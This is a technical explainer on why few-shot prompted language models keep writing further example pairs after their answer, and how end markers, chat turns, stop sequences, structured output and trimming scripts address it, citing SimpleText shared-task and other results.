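On the medical texts, all models except OpenAI's and the Flan models inserted far more words than on the other test sets. Kew and colleagues attribute this to possible unrelated content and "endless generations". The largest LLaMA model's BERTScore was 81.6 on Wikipedia sentences but 12.2 on medical texts. The score of the instruction-tuned BLOOMZ fell from 82.1 to 12.9, so instruction tuning did not reliably prevent the problem.

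Kew and colleagues checked 300 outputs by hand and found hallucinations, repetition and copies of the prompt, especially from the smaller T5 models. Hallucinations appeared in 36% of outputs from the models with the best readability scores, but in 2.7% of those from the models that did best on LENS, a score learned from human ratings. They drew the sample from models that ranked highly on at least one measure, so it doesn't show how often the typical model failed.

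The character between demonstrations can also affect the answers. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, tried 30 separators, including commas, hash signs and line breaks, on instruction-tuned models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy differed between the best and worst separators by 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with a question mark.

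Su and colleagues found that line breaks and exclamation marks were good separators overall. Naming the separator in the prompt also helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 14.2 points. They measured accuracy, not whether the models wrote further pairs. A separator that makes the examples easier to tell apart might also make the model more likely to start another one.

The bridge prompt can therefore keep its blank lines and field names, but each source and each simplification should be on one line, however long. In the first version, some sentences ran onto a second line, so a line break could come in the middle of a sentence as well as at the end. Keeping "Original:" identical in every pair also makes any further pair the model writes easier to find.

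### What to put after each answer

An end marker is a fixed string, such as the line "END OF ANSWER", that the user adds after each demonstrated answer. The demonstrations teach the model to write the marker, so software can detect where the answer ends. They don't teach the model to stop there, because another "Original:" follows every marker in the prompt. After writing its answer and the marker, the model is therefore still likely to start a new pair.

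A blank line can also act as a boundary, but only if no answer contains one. A distinctive marker also works for answers with several paragraphs, provided it never occurs in the sources. The marker doesn't help if the model omits or rewords it, so a trial run should include a check for both.

*Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) describes a model that learned through training to stop at a special marker. The researchers left the marker out of their test prompts because the model would otherwise have stopped there instead of responding. An ordinary model has not been trained to stop at "END OF ANSWER".

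With an instruction-tuned model, the prompt can show the model where to stop if each demonstration is a separate exchange in the chat. The user's program sends the first original sentence as a user message and its simplification as the model's reply, does the same for the second pair, and then sends the query as the last user message. Chat formats close each of the model's turns with an end token, so the context contains two answers directly followed by end tokens. A plain-text prompt has no such end tokens. In the toy calculation, two endings and no continuations would make the chance of stopping 3/4.

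This is different from pasting the whole few-shot prompt into one user message, where each answer still runs straight into the next source and no demonstration shows a model's turn ending. The model will probably stop anyway because of its instruction tuning, but the demonstrations don't reinforce this.

Researchers often paste the demonstrations this way. Su and colleagues put the demonstrations and the question in one user message to imitate ordinary use. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) places the demonstrations as a single block of text in one of four positions, at the start or end of either the system message (the chat's general instructions) or the user message. Results from such prompts may not apply to demonstrations in separate turns.

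A search found no study that counts further pairs under both arrangements, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The benefit also depends on the software, so before relying on separate turns, the user should check the full text sent to the model to confirm that an end token follows each example reply. A base model has not learned the chat format, so it needs the plain-text version.

### Where to put the instruction

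In a plain-text prompt, the instruction should come before the demonstrations, so that the model can treat them as examples of it. Kew et al. and Cohen et al. both used this order. In a chat, the instruction can go in the system message, so that the user messages contain only the sentences.

The query has to come last. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* includes a layout that puts the question before the demonstrations. This can work in a chat, because the software closes the user's message and opens the model's turn. With a base model, the text would end with a finished pair, so the model would probably write another input instead of answering the query.

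The instruction can also include the length of the list. For example, "The list has three sentences, and the first two are examples" is evidence that the text will end after the third. This should help most with instruction-tuned models. The pairs may influence a base model more than the stated length does, just as the flips in the coin experiments influenced base models more than a stated bias did.

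### Whether to ask for the simplification only

Instruction-tuned models often add a greeting, a comment or an explanation of their changes. A request such as "Write only the simplified text" is meant to prevent these additions and takes only a few words, but the model can still produce them.

One of Largey and colleagues' fine-tuned Mistral models kept repeating the instruction and the input before its response, so they instructed the next version to start the response with "Simplification:" and had a script split the output at that word. An earlier LLaMA model without this instruction produced so much extra text that they didn't submit its results. A start marker makes it easy to remove text before the answer, but not text after it.

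In the plain-text bridge prompt, "Simplified:" already marks where the answer starts, so the instruction only has to deal with the end. The rewritten prompt looks like this:

```
Rewrite the last original sentence in plain English for adults with no
technical training. Use common words and keep every fact and number.
The list has three sentences, and the first two are examples. Write only
the simplified text, then the line END OF ANSWER.

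Original: Nocturnal enuresis persisted in 14% of participants at twelve-month follow-up.
Simplified: A year later, 14% of the people in the study still wet the bed.
END OF ANSWER

Original: The intervention group exhibited attenuated glycaemic variability relative to controls.
Simplified: Blood sugar went up and down less in people who got the treatment than in people who did not.
END OF ANSWER

Original: Ultrasonic testing of the bridge revealed subsurface fatigue cracks in nine girder welds that had passed visual inspection.
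Simplified:
```

This version suits a base model, or an instruction-tuned model that the user calls without a chat format. It still needs software that acts on the marker, because the model may well write "Original:" again after the marker.

In a chat version with examples, the system message would contain only the first two sentences of the instruction and the request to write only the simplified text. Each of the two pairs would become a user message and an assistant reply. The field names and "END OF ANSWER" would be left out, because the chat format already separates sources from answers and closes each answer with an end token.

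### Precautions at SimpleText 2025

In one part of SimpleText 2025, two teams, from the University of Southern Maine and Georgia Tech, submitted pairs of runs, one ordinary and one with a precaution against spurious content. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues aligned each output with its source and looked for an extra sentence after the output had covered the source. They call this method an imperfect proxy, particularly for long documents.

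| Team and run | Outputs with spurious content | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maine, ordinary run | 394 of 9,160 sentences | 4.3% |
| Maine, instruction to stay with the source | 17 of 9,160 sentences | 0.2% |
| Maine, same instruction plus a checking program | 15 of 9,160 sentences | 0.2% |
| Georgia Tech, ordinary run | 206 of 9,160 sentences | 2.2% |
| Georgia Tech, with a revision step | 477 of 9,160 sentences | 5.2% |
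| Georgia Tech, ordinary run on documents | 538 of 666 documents | 80.8% |
| Georgia Tech, documents with a revision step | 504 of 666 documents | 75.7% |

Largey and colleagues at Maine changed several things at once, so their results are weaker support for a better prompt than they appear. Their ordinary run used a version of Llama 3.1 that they had fine-tuned for simplification, while the other two runs used Llama 3 without fine-tuning. The new prompt included the source paragraph and said that the simplification must be grounded in it and must not be spurious. Any of these changes could have reduced the number of extra sentences.

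Fine-tuning may have been part of the problem. After the competition, Largey and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 without their fine-tuning, and it scored 42.1 SARI on sentences, compared with 31.3 for the fine-tuned version. But the untuned version also stored its weights at higher precision, and they don't report a count of spurious content for it.

Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues mention that the Maine team changed its prompts to get only the simplified text. But the instruction for the ordinary run already included a request for this, and that run still had 394 cases, so the request alone can't explain the improvement.

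The last two Maine runs are easier to compare because they used the same model and initial prompt. In the second, a classifier checked each output and sent it back to the model if it seemed spurious, with a limit of five attempts. The count fell only from 17 to 15, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The Georgia Tech team's ordinary sentence-level run already used a detailed few-shot prompt. In *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification*, Marturi and Elwazzan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B each sentence with its source document and the next sentence. The model first chose whether to rephrase, split, merge, delete or leave the sentence, then wrote the simplification. Because the model was given the next sentence, some of the 206 cases may contain real information from it.

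As a precaution, Marturi and Elwazzan (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, had the same model revise its first output against a source text. The revision prompt told the model to make the text agree with the source and return only the corrected version. The model stayed the same, but the added revision step means this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a prompt's wording either.

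The revised sentences' average length rose from 48% to 96% of the source's length, and SARI fell from 43.0 to 33.4. If the reference text was the whole document, the model could have added accurate facts from other sentences in it. An extra sentence containing those facts would still count as spurious because the count compares the output with one source sentence.

For documents, the ordinary run first summarised the text and then used the summary to guide the simplification. The revision step reduced the number of outputs with extra content by only 34. The revision prompt asked the model to correct unsupported statements, but an extra sentence after a complete answer can still agree with the source. If the prompt doesn't prevent such sentences, a script has to remove them after generation, along with any comments by the model.

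## Ending generation after the answer and trimming the output

The rewritten bridge prompt has "END OF ANSWER" after each example simplification, but that line can't stop the model by itself. An output ends when the model produces an end token, when the software running the model halts it, or when a script cuts the text afterwards. An end token is the cleanest ending because it doesn't require a rule for detecting where the answer stops, so it makes sense to get that working first and use stop sequences and trimming as safeguards.

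### How a model learns to stop

Instruction tuning makes the end token likely wherever a response looks finished. Base models lack this training, and without demonstrations they may not answer at all. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* includes an example in which Qwen3-8B's base model responded to a problem with a single sentence that ended in a colon, and gave no answer. With five demonstrations, base models mostly did answer, but they often went on to write more question-answer pairs.

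The effect on length is large. The paper reports the total uncertainty of a model's outputs (CE\*) and a measure per token (GenPPL), from which the average length follows:

```
average length = CE* / ln(GenPPL)
Qwen3-8B base, mathematics, five demonstrations: 380 / ln(1.37) ≈ 1,210 tokens
```

The table gives the results for mathematics problems, with outputs capped at 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Base, no demonstrations | Base, five | Tuned, no demonstrations | Tuned, five |
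|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 270 | 1,210 | 260 | 130 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 360 | 1,850 | 190 | 170 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 320 | 1,900 | 380 | 120 |

Demonstrations made the base models' outputs four to six times longer and the tuned models' outputs shorter. Across all four tasks, base outputs became clearly longer in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were Qwen's stories, which became shorter, and Gemma's sentence completions, which hardly changed.

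In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can gain by learning where to stop. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to fill a gap in a program, given the code before and after it. Each of the roughly 100,000 training examples ended exactly where the gap ended. They scored the models by exact match, so a correct line followed by an unwanted one counted as wrong. They then rescored the same outputs after trimming any lines beyond the number in the correct answer.

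| Model | Exact match, full output | Exact match after the cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, before fine-tuning | 45.7% | 52.0% | 6.3 points |
| 3 billion, after | 58.5% | 59.2% | 0.7 |
| 7 billion, before | 42.8% | 48.8% | 6.0 |
| 7 billion, after | 61.4% | 61.8% | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning raised the larger model's score by 18.6 points on full outputs but by 13.0 on cut ones, so better stopping accounts for roughly 5.6 points of the improvement. Both models were instruction-tuned before this training, which suggests that learning to end a chat reply doesn't fully teach a model where to end a piece of code. Cutting outputs this way is useful only in research, because it requires knowing the length of the correct answer.

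A model can also learn to stop too early. Most of the training examples were about one line long, and on a test that needed several lines, the smaller model's score fell from 27.1% to 11.0%. Erfanian and colleagues attribute the drop to a tendency to write short completions. Trimming can't repair such an output, because the model never wrote the missing lines. Someone fine-tuning a simplification model should therefore include answers as long as the ones the model will need to write.

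The training method also matters. Erfanian and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour a good completion over a bad one, on the same data. The larger model scored only 24.2% on the main test. They attribute this to output that ran past the gap, but trimming it to the right length raised the score only to 25.8%, so most of the failure on that test must have another cause. Their explanation fits better on a test with randomly chosen gaps in Python code, where trimming raised the score from 8.7% to 21.3%.

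Fine-tuning can also fail to teach a model to stop if the training file has no end tokens, because the model gets no practice in producing them. The same happens if the software uses the end token as padding to make examples equally long and then ignores all padding when it calculates errors. The model may then learn to write good simplifications without learning to end them. Printing one processed example before training can show whether it ends with an end token and whether that token counts towards the error.

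### When a tuned model still runs on

Even when a model has learned to stop, the software running it must use the chat format from training and end generation at the right tokens. Some models use one token for the end of a turn and another for the end of a document, so software that stops only at the document token will keep generating after the reply is finished.

In *Not stopping after first generation*, Techinix, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, described giving a Llama 3 model a chat prompt with five examples. The model generated an answer in the right format, followed by an apology for a mistake and a "corrected" response. After that came thanks to the user, a message about waiting for the next text, and several goodbyes. The raw output has an end-of-turn token after the first answer and after each later message. The model had therefore generated the token in the right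 place, but the software didn't stop generation there.

Another user solved the problem by giving the generation function a list of tokens that should end the output. The model's publisher later fixed the settings in the repository. Techinix had noticed that the base version didn't have this problem, so a tuned model with the wrong settings can behave worse than a base model.

In another Hugging Face thread, *Model gives itself instructions and keeps going and going and going?*, the extra text is much closer to a further input-output pair. The user gave a tuned Llama 2 model an article about vanadium in water pipes and asked for a headline. The model wrote one, then wrote a new instruction asking for an "elevator pitch" for the same paper and answered it. Next, it wrote an instruction containing an abstract the user had not supplied, about antibodies and tooth decay, and recommended the paper.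 The prompt had no demonstrations, so the model must have learned the pattern of instruction and response in training.

One commenter suggested using the marker that opens an instruction as a stop sequence. The original poster had already moved to another model, and a later user wrote that no stop sequence helped. The cause is unclear from the thread, but it could be the template, the training data or how the software handles stop sequences.

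Viewing the raw output with special tokens visible helps to identify why the model keeps writing after the answer. If an end token follows the answer but the text continues, the end-token setting is probably wrong. If there is no end token, the cause may be the chat template or, for a model the user fine-tuned, the training examples.

### Stop sequences on the bridge prompt

Software that supports stop sequences usually removes the stop sequence from the returned text. It must search only the output for the sequence, because the prompt already contains strings such as "Original:".

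AI21's *When will a language model stop generating text?*, a guide to the company's older Jurassic-2 models, recommends putting a string such as "==" between the examples in a few-shot prompt and using the same string as the stop sequence. A model that continues the prompt's pattern will probably write the separator before starting another pair, which ends generation.

The table compares four stop sequences on the bridge example. The first three apply to the original prompt and its made-up output, and the last applies to the rewritten prompt.

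| Stop sequence | Text returned | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Line break | "A test with sound waves found hidden cracks in nine of the bridge's" | Cuts any answer that continues on another line |
| Blank line | The whole answer | Loses every paragraph after the first |
| "Original:" | The whole answer and a blank line | Misses a changed field name |
| "END OF ANSWER" | The whole answer, if the model writes the marker | Misses an omitted or reworded marker |

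A line break fails as a stop sequence here because the answer in the constructed example runs onto a second line. It would work with the rewritten prompt, where each simplification takes one line, as long as the model follows that layout. But if the model starts its output with a line break, the software stops at once and returns nothing.

A blank line works for the one-paragraph bridge answer, but it fails if the model puts only one line break between its answer and the next "Original:".

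Maynez, Agrawal and Gehrmann (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation*, separated examples with blank lines and used blank lines to cut outputs. They tested models on summarising text and describing data, with one demonstration per prompt. The models often failed to follow the format, and some outputs ran to the maximum length. Even after the researchers trimmed outputs to the 95th percentile of the reference lengths, few-shot outputs were on average two to three times as long as the references. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures may not apply to newer ones.

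Stopping at "Original:" allows answers of any length and catches the most likely start of a further pair. It doesn't catch "Source:" or "Original sentence:", and it leaves in any comment the model writes before the field name. Stopping at either "Original:" or "END OF ANSWER", whichever comes first, is safer. Adding "Simplified:" is risky because some models repeat it at the start of the answer, and the software would then return an empty output.

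Software can also miss a stop string that the model has written correctly. For example, a blank line consists of two line-break characters, which might be one token, two tokens or part of a token that also includes the preceding full stop. A program that looks for one specific token will miss the other forms. Searching the decoded text avoids this, as long as the search can match strings that span more than one token.

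Some programs that generate several outputs at once keep the whole batch running until every output has met the stopping rule. An answer that ended properly can then gain further pairs while a longer one finishes. Applying the same stopping rule to each saved output afterwards removes these extra pairs. A test with one prompt won't reveal this fault, so the trial run should use the same batch size as the real one.

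### Length limits and structured output

A length limit stops generation after a fixed number of tokens, regardless of content. In the constructed example, the answer takes about 30 tokens and the further pair about 50, so a limit of 100 allows both. A limit of 40 would remove most of the pair but leave the start of the invented source, and it could cut off a longer answer.

A length limit is still useful as a backstop against output that never ends. It should be well above the length of the longest expected answer, with another rule to find where the answer ends. Many services report whether an output ended because it reached the limit. A program should set aside outputs that reached the limit for checking, since they may contain a cut-off answer or a complete one followed by extra text.

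Structured output controls the form of the response instead. The user supplies a schema, such as a JSON object with one text field called "simplified", and at each step the software rules out tokens that would break the schema. The model therefore can't write another input-output pair after it closes the object.

The model can still write another input-output pair inside the text field, because a schema normally restricts the type of content, not its meaning. A schema that allows a list of simplifications is worse, because the model could fill the list with invented items. For one query, the schema should allow only one answer, and a script should still search that answer for field names.

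### Which OpenAI interfaces accept stop sequences

Support for stop sequences depends on the interface and the model. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface accepts up to four stop sequences and leaves them out of the returned text, according to the company's help page. But OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the technical reference for that interface, says that parameter support can differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

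In the forum thread *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?*, a user reports that GPT-4o accepted a stop sequence but GPT-5.4 returned an error. According to documentation quoted in a reply, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini don't support stop sequences. *Stop sequence doesn't work with gpt-5.1-chat-latest* reports the same error for a GPT-5.1 chat model, although its predecessor had accepted stop sequences. A reply there recommends structured output instead.

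OpenAI's newer Responses interface has no stop setting, according to a reply in *Does Responses API support `stop` parameter or not?*. The user who asked had read a help article that suggested otherwise, so a trial call with the exact model and interface is more reliable than a general guide.

One possible reason for the change, suggested by a user in *I’m getting “400 Unsupported parameter”* and not by OpenAI, is that reasoning models write hidden text before their answers. A model might mention the stop string in this text while planning its answer, and the software would then halt before the answer began.

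If a service rejects stop sequences, the user's own program can stream the output and close the connection when the field name or marker appears. If the program receives only complete outputs, it can trim them afterwards, although the user will already have paid for the extra tokens. Software for running open models locally usually gives more control, including over which tokens end the output.

### Cutting at the first field name

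For a prompt with fixed field names, a short script can remove most further pairs:

1. Save the raw output, so that a mistake in the script doesn't destroy the answer.
2. Remove "Simplified:" if the output starts with it.
3. Find the first later line that starts with "Original:", "Simplified:", "END OF ANSWER" or a known variant such as "Source:".
4. Keep everything before that line and remove any blank space at the end.
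5. If nothing remains, or the output reached the length limit, set it aside for a person to read.

On the bridge output, the script keeps both sentences about the welds and removes the whole pair about merovidine. It checks only the starts of lines because a genuine answer might contain a phrase such as "the original: a steel bridge". The script should also record how often it cuts something, since a sudden rise could mean someone has changed the model, the template or the end-token setting.

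Because this script searches for field names, it misses an answer invented for an empty query and an added sentence such as "The bridge will need repairs before winter". To catch these, a program has to compare the output with the source.

### Removing text that doesn't match the source

In *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2023 SimpleText Track*, Hutter, Sutmuller and colleagues (2023) describe their script, which compared each output of their GPT-2-based model with its input and removed output sentences that had no direct overlap with the input. The model's additions were often plausible. For example, after simplifying a sentence about misinformation on social media, it added that fact and fiction are difficult to separate there.

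The team submitted one run with this clipping and one without. The table shows the results that Ermakova and colleagues report. The count of spurious sentences covers 757 inputs, and the other figures cover the 245 with new human-written simplifications.

| Measure | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious sentences | 213 | 0 |
| SARI | 33.02 | 33.47 |
| BLEU | 14.59 | 16.59 |
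| Output length compared with source | 1.26 | 1.01 |
| Output sentences per source sentence | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Reading grade level | 10.50 | 11.12 |

The fall from 213 to 0 mostly follows from the method, because the script and the organisers' count used nearly the same test of word overlap. The zero shows that the script worked as intended, but the output could still contain unsupported sentences that share a word with the source. The invented sentence about fact and fiction, for instance, repeats "social media".

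The change in length is more informative because it doesn't depend on the organisers' definition of spurious text. Clipping removed about half of the sentences beyond one per input. Some of the extra sentences that remained were probably legitimate splits of long sentences.

SARI rose by only 0.45 points, consistent with its low sensitivity to added text. On the full test set, Hutter and colleagues' script trimmed 40,449 of 152,072 outputs (26.6%), too many to correct by hand.

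These runs used no demonstrations, so the script removed added sentences rather than further pairs. It might handle a further pair badly. Like the organisers' count, a strict rule of no shared words would miss the invented source about merovidine, so the script would remove only its simplification. Ignoring common words would fix this case but make the script more likely to remove good text.

Suppose the bridge answer ended with "Inspectors had missed them." This is a fair simplification, but it shares only the common word "had" with the source. A helpful explanation, such as "Ultrasound is sound too high for people to hear", shares no complete word with the source. A script that ignores common words would delete both sentences. Matching related words, such as "inspectors" and "inspection", would keep the first sentence, but the script might still delete the explanation.

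In *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Track*, Papandreou, Bakker and Kamps (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to replace medical jargon with simpler language. An alignment test like the one for the Maine and Georgia Tech runs flagged 4,226 of 9,160 sentence-level outputs (46%) as possibly affected by this problem, although the prompt had asked for one simplified sentence. It also flagged 603 of 666 document-level outputs (91%), but the test is less reliable for whole documents.

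Some of the flagged text may have been useful explanations of jargon, but many other cases were "noise" or comments by the model. Papandreou and colleagues don't count the two separately, so deleting everything the test flagged could remove a lot of good material. Their fine-tuned BART models produced only 6 flagged sentences in one run and 1 in another, but these models also made more cautious changes.

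The safest order is to cut the output at field names first, since a new field name is strong evidence that the model has started another pair, and then compare the remaining text with the source. A person should usually review any sentence that matches the source poorly. Deleting such sentences automatically makes more sense where an unsupported claim would do more harm than a missing explanation.

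### Whether current chat models have solved the problem

Further pairs are mostly no longer a problem for someone who asks a current chat model to simplify one text. The model has learned to end its turn, and the service supplies the right template and end tokens. The mathematics results support this. After five demonstrations, the tuned models' outputs averaged only 120–170 tokens, so they are unlikely to have regularly included further pairs. The base models' outputs averaged about 7 to 16 times as many tokens.

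Papandreou and colleagues' results show that extra text in general is still common. With chat models, it is more likely to be a comment or an explanation than another source text and its simplification. A stop sequence set to "Original:" won't prevent those additions, so users of chat models may benefit more from a clear instruction and from checking the output against the source.

Further pairs are still a problem wherever someone uses a base model with demonstrations. They can also appear when people run small models on their own computers, because the user may have to choose the template and end tokens that a commercial service would set automatically. Fine-tuning a model without end tokens can also introduce the problem, even if the original model stopped correctly.

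A bad stopping rule in benchmark software can also distort comparisons between models. In one of Erfanian and colleagues' tests on blocks of code, the larger model scored 13.4% before fine-tuning. Cutting the same outputs to the right number of lines raised its score to 37.6%, above the 32.9% that the fine-tuned model scored with or without the cut. Without the cut, the original model would have seemed much worse than the fine-tuned one at writing the code, when its main weakness was that it kept writing after the answer.
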